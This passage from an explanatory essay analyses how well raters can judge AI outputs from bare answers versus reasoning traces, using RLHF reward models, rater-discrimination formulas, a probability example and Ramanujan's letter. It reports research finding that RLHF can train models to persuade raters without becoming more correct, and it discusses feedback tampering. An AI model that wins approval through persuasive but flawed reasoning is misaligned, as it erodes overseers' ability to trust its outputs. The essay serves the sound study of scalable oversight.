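# What is lost when raters see only an AI's final answer and cannot check it themselves

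## How AI outputs are rated and why the reasoning is sometimes hidden

AI developers score their systems' outputs to measure how good the systems are and to train them. The scores often come from raters, who may be people or other AI models. Raters grade summaries, proofs, computer programs and answers to questions, often without an answer key.

Many current language models write out long reasoning before they answer, so whoever sets up the rating has to decide whether raters see it. The reasoning gives raters something to check, but it also presents them with an argument for the answer, written by the model they are rating.

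### From a verdict to a reward

The best-known way to train on raters' verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking a rater to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and use those choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, they have the language model generate new responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use a reward model because human raters are slow and expensive, and the last step may run through thousands or even millions of batches.

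The usual reward model relies on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either. If one answer leads by 2 points, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is about 88%. Developers tune the model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under these predictions. This process doesn't check whether answers are correct, so if raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the best-fitting scores rank the wrong answer higher.

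Developers can also prompt a language model to act as a judge and use its verdict directly as the reward. When a program can check the output, by comparing it with a known correct answer or running tests on it, they can drop the rater altogether. Lambert treats this as a separate branch of training, called verifiable rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as areas where training still relies on expert labels and model ratings.

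*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is what developers really want, such as the correctness of a program. The human reward is the rating people give, usually in a hurry. The training reward is a cheap automatic stand-in for the human reward, and the only one of the three that training directly increases.

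In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the raters were students with ten minutes per program. A pilot study showed that they mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore set the training reward to 1 for any program that passed the two simplest benchmark tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49, so a reward that imitated the raters well also missed errors that they missed.

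### What the rater sees, what the label attaches to, and who knows the answer

A *bare final answer* is an output without any reasoning, explanation or evidence, such as a number, a yes or no, or a program with no comments or tests. A *reasoning trace* is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) stress in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that this text need not be a true record of how the model reached its answer. *Unaided verification* means deciding whether an answer is correct without an answer key, tool, test or explanation.

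Anyone who designs a rating scheme makes three choices, and it is easy to run them together.

Rating setups differ in what the rater sees. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) write the two basic options as J(q, a) and J(q, a, r), where the judge J sees the question q and the answer a, and in the second case also the reasoning r. Elasky and colleagues describe a series of setups in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer, then also a defence of the answer by the model that proposed it, and then also a separate critic's remarks.

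Rating methods also differ in which part of the output they score. Under *outcome supervision*, the whole output gets one score, which depends only on whether the final result is right. Under *process supervision*, the individual steps get feedback. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the standard trade-off that outcome rewards are hard to cheat when the check behind them is trustworthy, but don't directly show which steps helped. A preference between two whole responses also counts as outcome feedback, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats it as an extension of outcome supervision.

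To decide whether an answer is correct, a rater may have a *reference answer* (a known correct answer) to compare it with, a test to run, or only their own judgment.

Raters can still see the full reasoning under outcome supervision, although the term suggests that they see only the outcome. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision so that the learner observes every intermediate step but has no labels marking which steps are correct. The best-known experiment on the subject, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), had the same structure. It trained two kinds of reward model on solutions to competition mathematics, and both kinds read the full solutions. For the outcome version, a program checked the final answer and labeled the whole solution accordingly. For the process version, people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral.

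Lightman and colleagues gave the labelers the correct final answer, because it can help them clear up their own misunderstandings. They withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing the labelers towards one way of solving the problem. "Process supervision" in this experiment therefore meant that people judged the steps knowing the correct answer, which is easier than judging them without it.

### One problem under several schemes

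An example from Lightman and colleagues shows how much depends on these choices. The problem comes from the AMC 10, an American school mathematics competition. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one each of blue, green, orange, red and violet. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to Alice's. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents?

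The solution in *2006 AMC 10B Problem 17*, on LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, takes two lines. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls and exactly one colour appears twice. The bags match if he returns either ball of that colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3.

The model that Lightman and colleagues used to generate solutions got this problem right only 18.5% of the time. In the example, its solution starts with 30 possible outcomes, because Alice can choose any of five balls and Bob any of six. The bags match if the two exchange the same colour. The solution counts five ways to do this, one for each colour, and gives a probability of 5/30, or 1/6. The first mistake is the count of five, in the ninth step. For each colour, Bob has two balls he could return, so there are ten ways.

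| The rater sees | The label attaches to | Correctness comes from | What happens to the 1/6 solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Answer | Reference answer | The rater compares 1/6 with 1/3 and rejects it at once |
| Bare answer | Answer | Own judgment | The rater has to solve the problem, and the verdict is about as good as that solution |
| Answer and trace | Answer | Reference answer | The whole solution counts as wrong, including eight sound steps |
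| Answer and trace | Answer | Own judgment | The rater spots the miscount, or follows the argument and accepts 1/6 |
| Answer and trace | Steps | Own judgment | Eight steps pass; the ninth fails if the rater notices |
| Answer and trace | Steps | Own judgment plus reference answer | The rater knows that something is wrong and goes looking for it |

When raters have a reference answer, hiding the reasoning trace doesn't affect their verdict on the answer 1/6, because they just have to compare the two. The trouble arises only when raters must rely on their own judgment.

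Reference answers also have a weakness, because bad reasoning can reach the right answer. Suppose a model argued that the probability is 2/6 because there are two bags and six balls in Bob's bag. The argument is nonsense, but 2/6 equals the correct answer, 1/3. Any scheme that compares the answer with the key will accept it, while a careful rater who checks the steps will not. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grading misgrades such solutions.

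Giving raters the answer key also does little to help them check the reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and Mackay (2026) had eight language models look for errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions, with varying access to the reference answer. A trusted reference answer raised the models' mean balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on sound and on flawed solutions, from 0.637 to 0.796. Much of this gain seems to have come from comparing final answers. The share of errors the models caught rose by about 30 percentage points where the final answer was wrong, but there was no sign of improvement where a faulty argument had reached the right answer. Experiments that give raters an answer key are therefore little guide to how raters would do without one.

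### Why anyone would hide the reasoning

Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps, but it still failed to catch the miscount in the ball problem. The sentence with the error, "five colours, so five ways", also makes 1/6 look right.

The argument for hiding the reasoning trace is that it can persuade raters without informing them. Text from the system being judged can raise a rater's confidence by supplying something the rater can check and finds to be true, or just by sounding fluent, orderly and confident. The rater says "correct" either way, and the reward is the same. Training then reinforces whatever led to that verdict, so it favours information over persuasion only to the extent that raters can tell them apart. Wen and colleagues predicted on these grounds that RLHF could make models better at convincing people without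 making the models right more often, and they found this in their experiments.

This concern predates today's chatbots. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term *feedback tampering* for an agent's influence on how people train or update its reward function. A model whose arguments sway its raters arguably fits that description, even if it never changes any code and doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

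Reading the same reasoning can help some raters evaluate an answer but merely persuade others to accept it. Tu and colleagues found that weaker model judges accepted more wrong answers once they could read the reasoning, while stronger ones could sometimes find the errors in it. Asking raters whether the reasoning informed or merely persuaded them is unlikely to settle the question, because in the human study *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs? (2026)*, the formats that people preferred were not the ones that best helped them find mistakes.

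Palod and colleagues state the case for distrusting reasoning traces most sharply. They asked high-school graduates to judge answers to engineering-entrance problems too hard for them to solve, and called the traces "persuasive but not informative". Their results are slightly more favorable than that description, since participants who read the traces were 60.4% accurate, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. But each group had only 25 people, so the difference is weak evidence.

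Hiding the trace also does not remove misplaced trust based on the system's reputation. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) discuss *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. They expect it to grow when raters believe that the system knows more than they do. A rater with that belief may accept the answer "1/6" without any argument for it.

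The protection also has a drawback. In the ball problem, a rater who sees only "1/3" might work the problem out, make the same miscount as the model, get 1/6 and reject the correct answer. One sentence about the two balls of the same colour would prevent this error.

Two rates measure the trade-off. The *hit rate* is the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Raters' *discrimination* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero when their verdicts are unrelated to correctness and one when they are perfect. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters who read the reasoning traces accept 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, while raters who see only the answers accept 50% and 20%. Hiding the reasoning more than halves the false-alarm rate, but it also lowers discrimination from 0.4 to 0.3,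 so the verdicts are a worse guide to which answers are right.

Whether that trade-off is a bad one depends on how the ratings affect training. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The 50% may also change once training starts to favour the reasoning traces that raters accept. Training has much less to optimise when raters see only a number. The remaining questions are what raters lose when the reasoning is hidden, and when that loss outweighs the protection that hiding it provides.

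## What a rater can infer from an answer alone

A rater who sees only a question and an answer, with no answer key and no code or tests to run, can try the question themselves or judge the answer by how it looks and where it comes from. A simple model shows how much they can learn from their own attempt.

### A rater who solves or guesses

The rater solves the problem with probability s, and then accepts the output if it matches the right answer and rejects it otherwise. If the rater fails to solve the problem, they accept the output with probability g, whether or not it is correct. The value of g is near one for a trusting rater and near zero for a suspicious one.

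"Solving" here means determining, by any method, whether the answer is right. Someone who doesn't know how to find a solution to x³ − 5x² − 12x − 14 = 0 can still confirm the answer x = 7 by substituting it, so for this problem s is close to one for anybody who can multiply. The ball problem can't be checked this way because it has no equation to substitute 1/3 into.

If the output is correct, the rater accepts it when they solve the problem, and also when they fail to solve it but accept anyway:

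hit rate = s + (1 − s)g

If the output is wrong, a rater who solves the problem rejects it, so they accept it only when they have failed and guess in its favour:

false-alarm rate = (1 − s)g

Subtracting one from the other gives

discrimination = s

The guessing term has dropped out, so under these assumptions a rater can judge a bare answer only as well as they can solve the problem. Suppose two raters each solve 20% of the problems. One accepts 95% of the answers to problems they can't solve, which gives a hit rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 76%. The other accepts 5%, which gives a hit rate of 24% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. They make very different mistakes, but both have a discrimination of 0.2. Telling raters to be stricter lowers g but doesn't change s, so it doesn't improve their discrimination.

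A rater who trusts most answers will accept most of the correct ones, so a high hit rate is not evidence of skill. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. They recognised over 96% of the correct outputs but were bad at catching the incorrect ones. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) describe the same tendency in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*.

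### Why an accurate rater may reject nearly everything

The guessing policy does affect accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. How it does so depends on the *base rate* p, the share of correct outputs in the pool. On the problems they solve, the rater is always right. On the others they are right if they accept a correct output or reject a wrong one:

accuracy = s + (1 − s)[pg + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

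If a fraction p of the outputs are correct, a rater who rejects every item they can't solve will be right on 1 − p of those items, and one who accepts them all will be right on p. Any mixture of the two gives an accuracy in between. So when fewer than half of the outputs are correct, a rater who wants to be right as often as possible should reject everything they can't solve.

Suppose that 30% of the outputs are correct and the rater solves one problem in ten.

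| What the rater does with unsolved items | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects them all | 10% | 0% | 73% |
| Tosses a coin | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Accepts them all | 100% | 90% | 37% |

Out of 100 outputs, 30 are correct. The rater recognises three of them and rejects the other 27, along with all 70 wrong ones. That makes 73 right verdicts, three more than someone would get by rejecting every output without reading it. Only one in ten correct solutions gets any credit, even though the rater has done nothing foolish.

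When the base rate is above one half, the rater should instead accept answers to the problems they can't solve. If 70% of the outputs are correct, the same rater following this rule is again 73% accurate, but now every correct answer gets credit and so do 90% of the wrong ones. The threshold is one half only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the rater should reject unsolved items unless the base rate is above 75%.

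In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) asked six AI systems 755 questions about perovskite solar cells and collected 4,530 answers. A program had computed the answer key from 45,441 device records. Only 20.4% of the systems' answers were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with the key 79.6% of the time. The judges saw only the question and the answer, though the answers ran to a few sentences and so gave slightly more than a bare result.

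| Judge, without the key | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.3% | 11.1% | 0.58 | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.9% | 45.7% | 0.13 | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 58.0% | 0.20 | 49.2% |

Both small judges were far less accurate than a judge that rejected every answer would have been. The smaller one was slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it was less accurate than the larger one because it accepted more answers, and most of the answers were wrong. Claude Opus beat blanket rejection by about five points, and it rejected nearly a third of the correct answers. When given the answer key, it agreed with the computed answers 99.4% of the time, so it could interpret what it read.

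Raw agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is, because some agreement happens by chance. Norman (2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and found that correcting for chance agreement lowered their scores by 33 to 41 percentage points.

### Raters who trust a wrong attempt

The rater in this model knows when they have failed, but real raters often reach a wrong answer without suspecting it and then reject any answer that differs from theirs.

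Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, work out this case for model judges. Their judge privately answers the question, gets it right with probability c, and accepts the output only if the two answers agree. If there are k possible answers and the judge's mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, then

hit rate = c

false-alarm rate = (1 − c)/(k − 1)

discrimination = (ck − 1)/(k − 1)

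The false alarms occur when the judge and the system happen to choose the same wrong option. Discrimination is zero when c = 1/k, the expected score from random guessing.

This result is equivalent to the one above. Suppose the rater knows the answer with probability s and otherwise picks one of the k options at random. Their score is c = s + (1 − s)/k, and putting that into the formula gives a discrimination of s again. Chen and colleagues' formula corrects a test score for lucky guesses, leaving the share of questions the rater knows the answer to.

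On open questions with countless possible answers, two independent mistakes almost never coincide. A rater who accepts only answers that match their own therefore has a false-alarm rate of about zero, and discrimination equals c. This rule does little harm if most of the system's outputs are wrong, but it does more when the system is better than the rater. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the rater 50%. By rejecting every answer that differs from their own, the rater judges 55% of answers correctly, while accepting everything unread would give 90%. The rater would have to solve about 89% of the problems before this rule beat accepting everything.

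Raters can stick to their own answers even when they are given a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that model judges' scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted the judge's own answer.

### Raters who share the system's errors

So far, the rater's mistakes have been unrelated to the system's. But a rater who makes the same miscount as the system in the ball problem will confidently accept its answer of 1/6.

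Chen and colleagues account for shared errors by replacing the chance-coincidence term with a rate ρ, the probability that the rater reaches the same wrong answer as the system when the system is wrong. Discrimination becomes c − ρ, where c is the share of problems the rater solves. A rater who solves 60% of the problems but repeats 30% of the system's errors has a discrimination of 0.3. If ρ equals c, the rater's verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even if the rater does much better than chance on the questions.

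Shared difficulty hurts too, without any shared answer. Problems that defeat the system are probably harder for the rater as well. Let the rater solve a share s₁ of the problems that the system got right and s₀ of those it got wrong. Redoing the subtraction gives

discrimination = (1 − g)s₁ + g·s₀

If a rater accepts every item they haven't solved, their discrimination equals s₀, which is likely to be lower than s₁. For example, if s₁ is 0.5 and s₀ is 0.1, their discrimination is 0.1.

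The extreme case is a model that grades its own work. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges accept wrong responses more often when they wrote them, especially when they have no reference answer or only one they wrote themselves. This is usually called self-preference, but a judge that repeats the mistakes it made when answering would show the same pattern.

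Raters who see a system's verdict before forming their own tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong, according to evidence reviewed in the University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* Having raters write down their own answer first should make their errors less correlated with the system's, though it takes more of their time.

### What raters fall back on

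Few raters guess blindly. When they can't solve a problem they look for signs, and the model needs one change to allow for this. Let the rater accept unsolved items with probability g₁ if the output is correct and g₀ if it is wrong. Then

discrimination = s + (1 − s)(g₁ − g₀)

A sign helps only if correct answers show it more often than wrong ones do. If wrong answers look better than right ones, discrimination falls below s and the rater would be more accurate choosing at random.

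The most obvious sign is plausibility. A probability of 7/5 must be wrong, and so must a length in kilograms. Such checks rule out impossible answers, but a rater can't use them to choose between 1/6 and 1/3. In Han and colleagues' experiment, both small judges gave the top rank to the system that answered from memory, which was right 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Claude Opus was not misled by those, but it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried a database, compared with 6 to 11% for systems that searched text. Perhaps a computed figure looks right even when the query behind it was faulty.

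A familiar form also makes a rater more likely to trust an answer. Someone who knows that π²/6 is the sum of a famous series will more readily believe that an unfamiliar series sums to π²/6 than to 1.71. The letter of a multiple-choice option gives the rater no such clue. In an early test set-up, Chen and colleagues showed the judge only the option's letter, not its text. The scores carried no information, and the researchers had to discard the result.

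A rater can also go by the source's record. If a system has been right nine times out of ten on questions the rater could check, accepting its other answers is sensible and improves the rater's accuracy. The record helps the rater tell a good system from a bad one, but not one system's good answers from its bad ones, because the same record applies to all of them. Raters who habitually accept a system's answers without a record to justify it show automation bias.

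A majority vote is good evidence only when the voters make their errors independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine model judges provided only about as much evidence as two independent judges, because the nine shared errors.

### Ramanujan's letter

In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a 25-year-old accounts clerk in Madras without a degree, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. The letter listed over 120 mathematical results, almost entirely without proofs (Wolfram, 2016, *Who Was Ramanujan?*). Hardy was about as well equipped to judge them as anyone alive, but he could not settle many of them on his own.

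M. J. M. Hill, a professor in London, had already seen Ramanujan's statements about divergent series (sums that grow without limit or never settle) and concluded that "he has got on to wrong lines". In a letter about one of Ramanujan's papers, Hill also complained of unexplained symbols and a missing section. Two Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, apparently never answered his letters, though the evidence for their names is what Hardy's collaborator J. E. Littlewood remembered more than sixty years later. The Conversation's *The man who taught infinity* gives a harsher account, in which the first two people Ramanujan wrote to took him for a crank.

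Hardy was also suspicious at first. According to *From Obscurity to Fame*, from the Institute of Mathematical Sciences (IMSc) in Chennai, the letter first looked like a hoax, with known theorems in disguise. But he kept thinking about the formulas. IMSc writes elsewhere that he asked himself whether a fraud of genius or an unknown mathematician of genius was more likely, and went to discuss it with Littlewood that evening. They already knew some of the results, and could prove some of the others and disprove some. For these results, they were like raters who had solved the problem themselves.

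Hardy decided that the remaining formulas, which they could not verify, must be true as well, because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". In the model's terms, he was arguing that g₀ was close to zero, since false formulas would not look like this. This is a very good argument against forgery but a weaker one against honest error, because a gifted mathematician can sincerely believe something deep and false.

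In his reply to Ramanujan of 8 February, quoted in MacTutor's *8th February*, Hardy wrote that he had to see proofs before he could judge the work properly. He sorted the results into known ones, new curiosities, and ones that seemed new and important. Wolfram notes that Hardy put only the results on counting prime numbers straight into the important class. But Hardy's 1921 obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan*, calls the work on primes that Ramanujan did in India "definitely wrong" and adds that many of the results were false, not just the proofs. The leading terms of the formulas were right, but the approximations were much less close than Ramanujan supposed. Berndt agrees in *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers* and calls the underlying argument fascinating but unsound. Hardy's obituary also calls another formula from the letters, for the coefficients of a series, "quite untrue", though extremely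 interesting.

A correct result could also look wrong. Ramanujan's claim that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12 looks like nonsense, but it is correct as a statement about the zeta function, which is standard in the study of primes. Ramanujan knew how people would react to it. He told Hardy that if he had given his methods of proof, Hardy would have reacted as the London professor had. So he had some reason to send results without proofs, since his reasoning had counted against him and people had at least considered his formulas.

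Ramanujan also suggested that Hardy verify what he could and, if it held up, grant that there might be some truth in the foundations. This was a fair appeal to his record, because Wolfram finds the letter's sums and integrals essentially all correct. If Hardy had accepted the whole letter on that basis, he would have been right about most of it but wrong about the primes, and he could not have discovered the error from how well the other formulas held up.

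### How well the model fits

The best-known evidence on how people perform at the edge of expertise comes from GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and had unrestricted web access.

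Random choice gives 25%, so correcting for lucky guesses turns the non-experts' 34% into an s of 0.12 and the experts' 65% into 0.53. Under the model, a skilled outsider who spent half an hour judging each bare answer to these questions would have a discrimination of about 0.12. This is an extrapolation, because the participants answered the questions themselves and did not rate other people's answers. A proposed answer might have given them something to search for.

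The study is also dated. GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest 198 questions when GPQA came out. Chen and colleagues measured 73% on the same subset for DeepSeek-V4-flash, a 2026 model. People working without AI help have presumably not improved since then.

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether model judges grade worse on questions they can't answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with model solutions, and the researchers added 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning. The existing reference answers to 15 of those 40, written by GPT-4, were wrong or badly argued. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 responses. Five of the six models then graded the same responses. Because these five had also answered the questions, the researchers knew which ones each could answer correctly.

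The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is zero when a judge agrees with the experts no more often than by chance and one when they always agree.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
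| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The middle column is close to what the model predicts. When judges couldn't answer a question themselves, their verdicts were unreliable, and giving them a correct reference answer fixed most of the problem. The judges read full responses, including explanations, so seeing an explanation did not make up for being unable to answer the question.

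The first column fits less well, because a rater who can solve the problem should be nearly perfect and none of these judges was. Part of the reason must be that a judge who answers a question correctly once may not do so again while grading. But GPT-4o reached only 0.59 on those questions even with an expert's reference, so not knowing the answer can't explain all of its errors. The experts failed a response if any part of it was wrong, which is a hard standard to apply to a long text.

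The same study tested what happens when a rater trusts their own attempt. The researchers gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference and had it choose the correct one of two responses. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had got wrong.

Chen and colleagues compared solving and judging more directly. They measured how often a judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one, which would be 50% of the time for a judge that cannot tell them apart. On five-option questions in research mathematics, Claude Sonnet solved 27%, barely above chance, and scored the correct answer higher 49% of the time. On factual questions with free-text answers, it solved 57% and scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, just under the formula's upper limit of 78%. Four judges from other developers showed the same contrast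 between the two subjects.

The factual result would have looked even better if the researchers had compared right and wrong answers only across different questions. Claude Sonnet's figure was 86% on those comparisons, but 74% when both answers were to the same question. A judge can get the higher figure partly by recognising easy questions, which are more often answered correctly, and it can do that without reading the answer.

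Using the model in practice requires an accurate value for s, and published test scores tend to be too high. Claude Sonnet scored 84% on the hardest GPQA questions if only those it answered are counted, but 63% if unfinished ones count as failures. It scored 55% on similar questions that it was less likely to have seen in training.

Claude Haiku, a smaller model, judged GPQA answers better than the formula predicted from its 54% score on the questions. Easy questions may have inflated this result, as they did for Claude Sonnet. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the weaker judge gained more from seeing a candidate's answer and reasoning, which helped it solve questions it could not solve alone.

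## What reasoning adds in mathematics, proofs and code

A rater who sees only the answer can judge it about as well as they can solve the problem. Extra material helps if it lets them settle questions they couldn't settle alone, and sometimes a very short text is enough.

### Answers that certify themselves

Suppose an AI says only that 8051 is composite, meaning that it is a product of two smaller whole numbers. A rater who checks this by hand, trying the primes in order, will fail 22 times before reaching 83. If the AI instead writes "8051 = 83 × 97", the rater can check the claim with one multiplication, without trusting the system or knowing how it found the factors.

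A *certificate* is material that makes a claim much easier to check than to establish from scratch. It need not explain anything. For example, a system might factor 8051 by writing it as 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), but a rater who already has the factors 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying, without seeing that reasoning.

A rater can check some answers without seeing the reasoning behind them. They can multiply out a factorisation, substitute a root back into its equation, or test a counterexample against the claim it is meant to refute. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small counterexample in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes out a version that accidentally allows zero, which a = b = c = 0, n = 3 refutes in one line.

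The answer to a famous problem can also be easy to check, however hard it was to find. The Jacobian conjecture, as stated in Tao (2026), *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, is that a map given by n polynomials in n complex variables has an inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the polynomials' derivatives, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in dimension three. A rater can use routine algebra to confirm that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place.

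A rater loses very little by not seeing the reasoning behind answers like these. But a rater can't confirm an answer that comes from counting, such as the 1/3 in the ball problem, from the answer alone.

When an answer is a minimum, an example that reaches it doesn't prove that nothing smaller works. Suppose the question is how few positive cubes add up to 23, and the answer is nine. The sum 8 + 8 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 shows that nine are enough. To confirm that eight are too few, the rater needs an argument. The only cubes no larger than 23 are 1 and 8. At most two 8s fit, which leaves seven 1s, and using fewer 8s would take more cubes.

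A claim that no solution exists is especially hard to check from the final answer alone. If a system claims that x² = 3y² + 2 has no whole-number solutions, a rater can test many pairs of numbers without finding a solution and still not know whether the claim is true. The proof is that the right-hand side leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, while a square leaves only 0 or 1. A rater who sees this reasoning can easily check the answer, but hiding it leaves them with only the claim.

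The wording of the question also affects whether a rater can check a bare answer. A "yes" to "Is 8051 composite?" includes no proof, but the answer to "What are the factors of 8051?" includes 83 and 97, which the rater can multiply to confirm that 8051 is composite.

### What a limited judge can settle

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, makes this distinction precise. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) use it in *AI safety via debate* to describe how far a weak judge can supervise a strong system. They replace the human rater with a program H that must run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The system it judges has unlimited computing power.

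| What the judge H works from | Condition for a "yes" | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The question q | H(q) = 1 | P |
| The question and a written certificate x | H(q, x) = 1 for some x | NP |
| A certificate x and a rival's reply y | For some x, H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| A long exchange between two rival provers | The same pattern, with many alternating moves | PSPACE |

A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question leaves the judge in the top row, because the judge must still work out the answer from the question.

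A certificate can let a judge confirm an answer that would be hard to find alone. Suppose the judge wants to know whether some of the numbers in a list of 40 add up to exactly 1,000. There are over a trillion possible selections, but if the system names one that works, the judge only has to add it up. Most specialists believe that some problems with quickly checkable answers can't be solved quickly (that NP contains more than P), though nobody has proved it. How useful a certificate is also depends on who is checking. A computer can quickly test whether a number is prime, so it can show that 8051 is composite without finding the factors, but a person with a pencil needs them.

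PSPACE covers every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes counting, for which a short certificate is usually unavailable. Irving and colleagues explain how two provers can settle a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge makes her split the total, and she says 95 lie below 500 and 74 above. Bob knows the upper half contains only 73, so he challenges that figure. Alice splits it again, and Bob again challenges the half where she is wrong. If a total is false, at least one of its halves must be false, so Bob can always find a false one to challenge. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For primes below a trillion, 40 rounds would be enough. If Alice's first answer was true, Bob has no winning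 challenge.

Irving and colleagues say that these results are only analogies. One difference especially important for raters is that an NP certificate must be impossible to fake, meaning that no text x may pass the check if the claim is false. A program that checks two factors by multiplying them meets this condition, but a person reading a page of prose doesn't, because some wrong arguments will convince them. For those arguments, H(q, x) = 1 even though the claim is false, and a system that searches for an acceptable x may well find a persuasive mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the human judge to detect, and they propose debate as a remedy.

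The ability to ask questions also matters. A limited judge who can question a single unlimited prover can also reach PSPACE, a result that *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* cites. A rater can't question a reasoning trace, because it is a fixed text, so a rater who reads one is in the second row of the table at best.

### Why an ideal rater never loses by seeing more

One argument against hiding anything from raters is that a rater who sees the reasoning can always ignore it, so they should do at least as well as one who never saw it. David Blackwell proved a general form of this in 1951. If one source of information is a degraded copy of another, then anyone who makes the best possible use of what they see does at least as well with the original, whatever decision they face. This applies to raters because an answer alone is a degraded copy of the answer with its reasoning.

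As an invented example, suppose a system produces 100 outputs, of which 60 are correct. A rater who knows only this should accept them all and will be right 60 times. Now suppose the rater also sees the reasoning traces, which look careful for 40 of the correct outputs but only 10 of the wrong ones. Outputs with careful-looking traces are then correct 80% of the time, and the others only 40%. An ideal rater accepts the first group, rejects the second and is right 70 times.

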